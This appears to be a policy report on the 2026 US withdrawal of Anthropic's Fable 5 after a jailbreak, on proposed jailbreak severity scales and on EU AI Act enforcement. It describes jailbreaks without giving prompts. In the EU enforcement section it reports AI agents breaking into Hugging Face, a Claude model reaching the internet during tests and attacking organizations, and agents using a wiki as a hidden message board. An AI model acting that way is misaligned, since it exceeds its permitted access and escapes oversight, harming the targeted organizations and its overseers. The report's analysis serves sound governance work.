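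Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, which the Washington Post had reported. Officials approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off one such company when the government asked.

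The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so some officials wanted controls for reasons that had little to do with Fable's safeguards. Amazon's report strengthened their case.

### From a test at Amazon to the cabinet

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a member of Glasswing. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, which would ordinarily have fixed the problem privately.

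But on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models. The government may have played a larger part than this account suggests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5.

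At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then convened a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder. The cabinet members and presidential advisers now deciding how to respond had heard about the finding from executives, and the people who understood it worked for Amazon and Anthropic.

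Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention a government tester reproducing the attack before the order. CAISI could have tried, since its staff seem to have tested one of the two models days earlier, but Transformer reports that it played only a minor part in the decision. AISI had also jailbroken Fable 5, as Anthropic disclosed in the document published with the model, but the officials who defended the order cited Amazon's report instead. Amazon's access to the cabinet may have mattered more than the strength of its attack.

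### The order of June 12

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Decoder places the 90-minute deadline after this letter. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

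The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and French politicians cited the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI.

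Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets Commerce send a company a private letter requiring a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, but it had never sent one that shut out every foreigner. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the law was not designed for models that people use over the internet.

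The letter gave no technical details either. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" from the government and had to infer which report the officials meant. The government also did not publish what a repaired model would have to withstand. A law regulating how developers find and fix flaws would have given Anthropic the prompts, a repair deadline and a retest.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

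The administration's case is largely about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a credible partner of both sides had found a hole in Fable's guardrails. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials also saw the jailbreak itself as much more serious. According to FOX Business, they were concerned that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities.

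Anthropic called the bypass narrow, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, naming its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask, which Fable 5 was meant to answer.

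Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. It named the models it had tested, so Amazon or CAISI could contradict it if the results were wrong, whereas officials have published nothing to support the claim about Mythos's full abilities. But Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers tried, and does not show how much a skilled attacker could have got out of Fable 5 with the same technique and another week. Officials who had just learned of the bypass had some reason to want the model paused until that was known.

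Most of the evidence about each side's conduct comes from anonymous sources, who disagree even about whether Amodei was reachable that Friday. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish why. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Press reports said officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. If so, Anthropic could not have agreed, because no developer knows how to build them.

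### The repair and the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, to meet White House officials. The talks ended in deadlock on Tuesday. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for variations on the technique, which an attacker would try next. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost very little, and the classifier's main effect may have been to give the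 government a reason to lift the order.

CAISI's role in the return is clearer than its role in the withdrawal. Its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so. CAISI has not published its own assessment. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view fairly, the government's testers thought highly even of the old safeguards, which Commerce had found too weak for the model to stay on the market.

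On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, GovCon Wire reported. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

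Steptoe lists three conditions for the model's return: Anthropic must search its own products for security flaws, tell officials about malicious use, and plan later launches with them. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for research, and technical staff to work with them. Government testers could learn a good deal from this, but the promises don't bind other developers.

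### Two ways to grade a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so they had no common way to settle whether this one justified a withdrawal. Two proposals appeared within weeks. Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. The draft that Anthropic published after Fable's return adds up scores on four criteria:

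- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

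The same jailbreak can become less severe over time, because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

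The scale that CNAS proposed on June 26 describes a jailbreak by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion, without assigning points or levels. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, for many in one field or across several fields. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an AI agent. Anthropic's draft does not score depth separately. Unlocks means how dangerous the released content is, and diffusion means how many people could obtain or reproduce the attack. CNAS would match the response to the risk, with options ranging from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities and cutting off public access.

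The public facts allow only a rough score for Fable 5, and it depends on whose account is correct.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (Anthropic) | Zero, because weaker models could do the same | High, with access to Mythos's full cyber abilities |
| Breadth (Anthropic) | Low: several vulnerabilities, but one kind of task | High |
| Ease of weaponization (Anthropic) | Unclear: demonstration code for one vulnerability | Unclear |
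| Discoverability (Anthropic) | Low while Amazon kept the technique private | Higher, if six companies found a workaround within days |
| Universality (CNAS) | A few requests in one field | Many requests in one field |
| Depth (CNAS) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unlocks (CNAS) | Help already available elsewhere | Severe |
| Diffusion (CNAS) | Few people | Several companies, perhaps a Chinese-linked group |

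If Anthropic's account is correct, the jailbreak is a CJS-0, and CNAS's approach would call for a patch at most. If the officials' account is correct, it would rank high on both scales. The central disagreement is whether the technique gets anything out of Fable 5 that people cannot get from other models. Skilled testers could check this.

CNAS would give that job to CAISI and the NSA. Anthropic plans to use its own scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks. It would then be assessing its own product, and could close a case by finding that a rival's model did equally well. The scale would be more credible if CAISI scored capability gain.

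### Licensing without published standards

Trump's June executive order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. Critics argue that the administration created such a system anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes this argument at length. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

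In this view, developers treat the government's requests as orders because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, warns that without public rules a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. He does not allege that either has happened.

Conservative and libertarian-leaning critics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary testing program as an involuntary system of preapproval. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, objected to restrictions in general, arguing that criminals ignore export rules and foreign rivals would catch up. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but by the end of June he was warning that limits on access to leading models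 could undercut the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The White House rejects the description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios in July, adding that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model. The June order can also be defended on its merits. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Just Security points out that, without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have had no option but to send a private letter to one company.

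The White House's denial is hard to accept for Fable 5. Lutnick imposed a license requirement by letter and later announced that the government had approved the model. In his June 26 letter, he also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", as quoted in The AI Daily Brief. The denial is more plausible for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI received a request and not an order. But an administration official had told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the government before release, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

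Many of the critics would accept a power to stop releases if Congress defined it. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted, and called on Congress to create a framework for testing and approving such models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the existing arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and was applied after customers had begun using the model.

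Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation, telling Politico there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS. CAISI is small, but it already employed people who could test Fable 5. More staff would have made little difference to the June decision unless officials had also waited for their test results.

### The unpublished framework

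The White House says it finished its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models on August 1. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it.

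In mid-October the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. AISI had encountered this sharing problem in September. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

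Officials have a reason to keep some of the review classified, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them.

By December 2026 the government had, at least formally, a standing process for reviewing new models, but outsiders could not tell how it worked or whether it included the fixed route for jailbreak reports that CNAS had asked for in June. Without such a route, the next company to find a jailbreak in a competitor's model would again have to choose which official to call.

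## The EU AI Office and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU published detailed safety expectations for advanced AI models a year before it began to enforce them, whereas the American framework is secret. The AI Office, a directorate of the European Commission (the EU's executive), handles enforcement. It also issues guidance on the EU's AI Act and organized the writing of the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the AI Office can legally demand access to a model and ask for a fine if the developer refuses.

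### A regulator with about 40 safety staff

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the AI Office has the authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and can be built into other companies' products. A developer therefore answers to one regulator on these rules instead of 27 national ones.

About half of the EU AI Office's staff work in its units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission official in July 2026, the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance. The office has six units in all, and the others include teams for robotics, health and the spread of AI through European industry, according to the European Commission's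 *European AI Office*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The office has also hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who studies how to verify and control AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. Abate will support its model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the office. Like CAISI, the office has to both promote and examine AI, although it assigns the two jobs to different units.

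### Duties, powers and dates

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with abilities equal to or beyond those of the most advanced models. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware from theft and tampering. Article 55 does not mention jailbreaks, but attacking a model to test it would almost certainly involve trying some. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains the four duties in its guide to the code.

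The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the powers to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Existing models have until 2027 to comply, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Amendments in 2026 postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, but did not change these dates.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers article by article.

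| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Several rounds of requests since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others do it, and demand access | None announced |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

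The 3% limit on fines is higher than the €15 million limit for any company with annual sales above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if its model turns out to be safe. Before issuing an order, the Commission would normally hold talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

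The law firm CMS describes a proposed regulation that would set out how evaluations work. The Commission could appoint independent experts and require access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. Companies facing a fine would have the right to see the file and respond. Access to the weights would let testers study a model without its safeguards. AISI and CAISI can do this only when a developer agrees.

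### How outside experts wrote the code

Article 55 states its duties in a few lines, while the code's chapter on safety and security is 40 pages long. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening session on September 30, 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Four working groups then discussed successive drafts. The companies that would have to follow the code also had a separate workshop that October.

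The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first draft on November 14. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) concentrated on clarifications, missing details and proportionality, according to its chairs. The largest visible change came in March 2025, when the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which could have given officials something specific to check. It stated that readers should not expect any in the final version either. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

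The final text appeared on July 10, 2025, about two months after its deadline. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments on systemic risk, down from 16 in the third draft. The lower number does not necessarily mean weaker duties, since the drafters could have merged commitments without dropping their content.

The cover of Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* names its three chairs and six vice-chairs, so its authorship is much clearer than that of a bill in Congress. They describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The chapter does not connect its wording on jailbreaks to any particular test, and it came out five months before AISI published its two-year record. But AI researchers helped write it, including Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International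 AI Safety Report 2026*.

Companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, those that sign can use the code to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. The page lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies whose models CAISI has tested, are not on the list either.

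### What the code requires on jailbreaks

The main requirement, in a measure on safeguards, is that a signatory's protections be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Fine-tuning is extra training, which an attacker can use to remove a model's refusals. The signatory must also consider how it distributes the model, which matters most when it plans to publish the weights.

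The company's own risk framework determines what counts as "sufficiently" robust. For each systemic risk, the company normally defines levels of model capability, describes the protections required at each level and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin in case someone gets past the safeguards. Every signatory must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

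An appendix ties the amount of testing to how much a company relies on its safeguards. If a model knows too little biology to help build a weapon, its refusals in that field need little testing, but if only a classifier stops it from helping, the company must attack that classifier broadly and in depth. Testers must get as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could. The company must normally also bring in independent evaluators and give them suitable access, which may include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. AISI has often found a universal jailbreak within hours, so 20 days should also leave time to test a repair.

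The company sends the results to the AI Office in a "Model Report". The report compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place with what it can do without them, and describes the safeguards' limitations. It also includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. An official with red-teaming experience could use these samples to judge whether the company had tried serious attacks or only easy ones.

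The report may arrive too late to affect a launch. It is due by the day the model goes on the market, but if the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later, provided the company first sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Officials may therefore receive the detailed jailbreak results after customers have the model.

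### A jailbreak found after release

Suppose an outside evaluator finds a universal jailbreak for biological misuse a month after a signatory launches a model. If the evaluator works under the code's access program and follows its rules, the company may not retaliate against the evaluator and normally may not delay publication of the finding by more than 30 business days. The company then decides whether the finding seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If it does, the company must reassess the risks and update its Model Report within a "reasonable amount of time". If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

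If a company decides that a jailbreak changes little, the AI Office may not hear of it until the next routine update, due every six months for the company's most capable models. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak Amazon found in Fable 5 changed little because weaker models could do the same work. Under the code, Anthropic would have made that judgment first, and the AI Office could have challenged it later by demanding the evidence.

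The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But these apply only when a company knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to harm. A jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone misuses it would be at most a "near miss", which has no reporting deadline of its own.

### Is the code workable?

The code clearly places the duty on the model's provider, and the duty covers filters on requests and answers as well as the model's own refusals. Anthropic argued that Fable 5's classifiers still worked after a hacker got past the model's refusals. That argument would therefore be relevant to whether the protections were adequate, but it would not exempt the model from the rules.

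Officials can check many of the code's duties, such as whether a company filed its report, hired outside evaluators and gave them enough time. They would find it much harder to prove that a safeguard was not "sufficiently robust", because the code sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum hours of attack testing. A company could also set a lenient risk threshold and then meet it. The AI Office would have to show that the threshold was unreasonable, and a company with good lawyers and more testers than the office could dispute this for a long time.

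The code's wording should remain applicable as testing methods change, because it lists no forbidden prompts and repeatedly calls for "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice. When AISI announced its automated jailbreak technique in February 2026, the standard for testing arguably rose without any amendment to the text. A company that still relied only on manual attacks would have had trouble calling its tests state of the art. But the AI Office can apply this standard only if its own staff follow the newest attacks closely.

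The duties also grow with a model's abilities, which helps keep them proportionate. The code comes close to combining capability thresholds with a process for finding and fixing flaws. It mainly lacks a deadline for repairs and a duty to let the person who found a flaw test the fix. The AI Office could ask a company for both in the talks before an order, then make the company's promise binding.

### Complaints from both sides

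Critics of industry influence had some reason to complain about the drafting. The headline of a news article on the third draft, *Latest draft Code for AI model makers tiptoes towards gentler guidance* (2025), expressed their view, and the loss of the performance indicators supports it. But the final text requires resistance to jailbreaks and, for most frontier models, outside evaluation. A numerical indicator would have been easier to enforce, but it might have had the same faults as a rule based on hours of attack.

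A bigger weakness is that signatories decide for themselves whether their models' risks are "acceptable", as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, arguing that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on evaluation results and the computing power a company used.

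AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) defends the code as a strong incentive that turns the act's general demands into concrete standards. Companies assess their own models first, but the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and reject the company's conclusion. This power answers the critics in law, but in practice the companies' declarations will stand unless the AI Office uses it often enough for them to expect a check.

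According to CADE, Meta refused to sign the code because it thought the rules would stifle innovation. The code does impose a real burden, requiring frameworks, reports, outside tests and ten years of records, but it largely builds on work that leading developers have begun voluntarily. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with the companies' existing commitments and practices. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the new requirement is to show a regulator the details they leave out of their system cards.

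Under the code, smaller companies can file less detailed reports, and a company can skip outside evaluation of a model that is as safe as one already on the market. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests than the older one, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. This exemption mostly helps developers of less capable models, since a new frontier model would usually score higher.

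### Mythos and the question from Parliament

Anthropic's Mythos model, which has strong hacking skills, raised doubts about whether the AI Office could handle such systems. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that, according to Virkkunen, most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also helping. From August, companies would have to answer requests and, where necessary, provide access to their models.

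The reply did not specify how many of the 40 could attack a frontier model's safeguards. The AI Office has much stronger powers than AISI, but its safety unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff. The July figure of 38 suggests the unit had not grown after Müller's question. However, the office can order a company to produce evidence that AISI might have to discover for itself, and it can bring in outside experts for evaluations.

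Before August, the EU had to negotiate for access to AI models like everyone else. It spent months seeking access to Mythos and reached an agreement only in June, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By September 10, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. ENISA can share its findings with the AI Office but does not enforce the AI Act.

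### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, had found the office very cooperative during the previous year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the requests were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

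Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. The answers about outside evaluators could show whether companies act on jailbreak reports. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

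Two incidents that summer then took over the office's agenda. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. Both incidents involved loss of control and cyberattacks, two of the four risks that the code requires signatories to cover, and neither began with an attacker jailbreaking a public model.

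OpenAI also filed an incident report about a separate case, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had the report but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the case weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Cornelißen reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said AI companies had to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

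In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the Hugging Face attack and the three breaches. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, says the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk writes that it also wanted information about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

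On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Touzet had said in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. A fine would also have political consequences. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

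The law may be a bigger obstacle than the politics. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that legal experts doubt the act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code partly supports this view, since it commits its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to managing risks during development and before and after a model goes on the market. But a voluntary code cannot extend the act to activities that the act exempts. If the exemption covers these tests, the AI Office will have little power over a model that does harm before its developer sells it. British MPs found the same gap in their own country's system.

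## Laboratories and technologist teams inside regulators

The EU AI Office's safety unit is among the newest technical teams inside a regulator. Older teams developed through work on online platforms, shopping and advertising, and the laws they help enforce barely mention AI models. These laws still apply when a company builds a model into a service that the regulator already supervises. European and British regulators had to rely on such laws in January 2026, after the chatbot Grok began producing sexualized images of real people when users asked for them.

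### Three teams and their place in the hierarchy

The European Commission launched the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in April 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to ECAT's *About ECAT* (2026), its staff inspect platforms' algorithms, run technical tests on them and advise on how regulators and researchers can get data. Digital Watch's *European Commission inaugurates European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* lists data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and lawyers among ECAT's staff. ECAT does not give a headcount.

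The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is part of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Another department, DG Connect, handles the Digital Services Act cases, so ECAT's scientists gather evidence for officials who report to different managers. ECAT has begun to turn to newer AI and scheduled a research workshop in Seville for November 25, 2026, on how generative AI is changing platforms and their risks, according to its *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (2026).

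Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced a Data, Technology and Analytics unit in October 2018 and had recruited 15 data scientists by the following May (CMA, 2019). The unit later grew to almost 50 people, including engineers and behavioral scientists, who work on the authority's cases and tools.

MLex reports that the CMA's total workforce has since fallen by 14% in a year, from the equivalent of 1,145 full-time staff to 988, after it offered a voluntary exit program. Menon (2026), in *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk*, found that a separate team, which supervises the largest technology companies, has shrunk by 16% since it gained its legal powers. Neither figure shows how many data scientists left. The CMA still plans to invest heavily in AI and data analysis to detect anti-competitive behavior, including collusion between pricing algorithms, according to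 White & Case's *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27*.

The FTC opened its Office of Technology in February 2023 under Stephanie Nguyen, who later co-wrote the guide for state regulators on working with technologists. The office is separate from the bureaus that bring consumer protection and competition cases, and lends staff to both. The FTC appointed a new chief technologist after the change of administration in 2025. In May 2025, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress he planned to cut the agency's total staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100.

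In all three bodies, a technologist who finds something must first persuade a lawyer that it is relevant to a legal duty. The lawyer must then persuade the commissioners or senior officials who decide the case.

### What staff tests have led to

The CMA's work on fake reviews is an example of a regulator checking again after companies promised to act. Between November 2018 and June 2019, CMA staff found more than 100 eBay listings offering fake reviews for sale and 26 Facebook groups where people traded them. In January 2020 both companies agreed to do more to find and remove such material. The CMA later found the trade continuing on Facebook and Instagram and intervened again. In April 2021 Facebook said it had removed another 16,000 groups and agreed to stronger measures.

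The searches needed little technical skill, and it is unclear how much of the work the data unit did. But the listings were public, so CMA staff could repeat the searches whenever they liked. When AISI tried to retest GPT-5.5, it could not do so freely.

A similar case under the DSA concerned advertising on TikTok. Large platforms must keep a searchable public library of the ads they carry, so that researchers can look for scams and propaganda. In May 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's library fell short, based partly on tests of TikTok's tools. ECAT probably ran the tests, since testing platforms is its job, but the Commission seldom identifies the staff who gathered its evidence. That December, TikTok made binding commitments to show ads in full with their links, update the library within 24 hours and add more ways to search it. Officials can check each of these commitments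 by using the library.

On the day it accepted TikTok's commitments, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found, among other things, that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that X's own ad library was unreliable. The Commission marked the full text of its decision (European Commission, *Commission Decision*, 2025) "sensitive" and limited it to people with a need to know, but a copy is on the website of the US House Judiciary Committee. Outsiders who want to know what a regulator's technologists contributed usually have to rely on much shorter press releases.

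The FTC's clearest example dates from 2012, before it had an Office of Technology, when its staff tested 400 children's apps. Nearly 60% sent information from the device to the developer or, more often, to an advertising network or other outside company. Only 20% disclosed anything about their privacy practices. Nine days after publishing the results, the FTC adopted a change extending its children's privacy rule to many of the identifying numbers used to track devices. It had proposed that change in 2011, so the tests strengthened the case for a clause that lawyers had already drafted.

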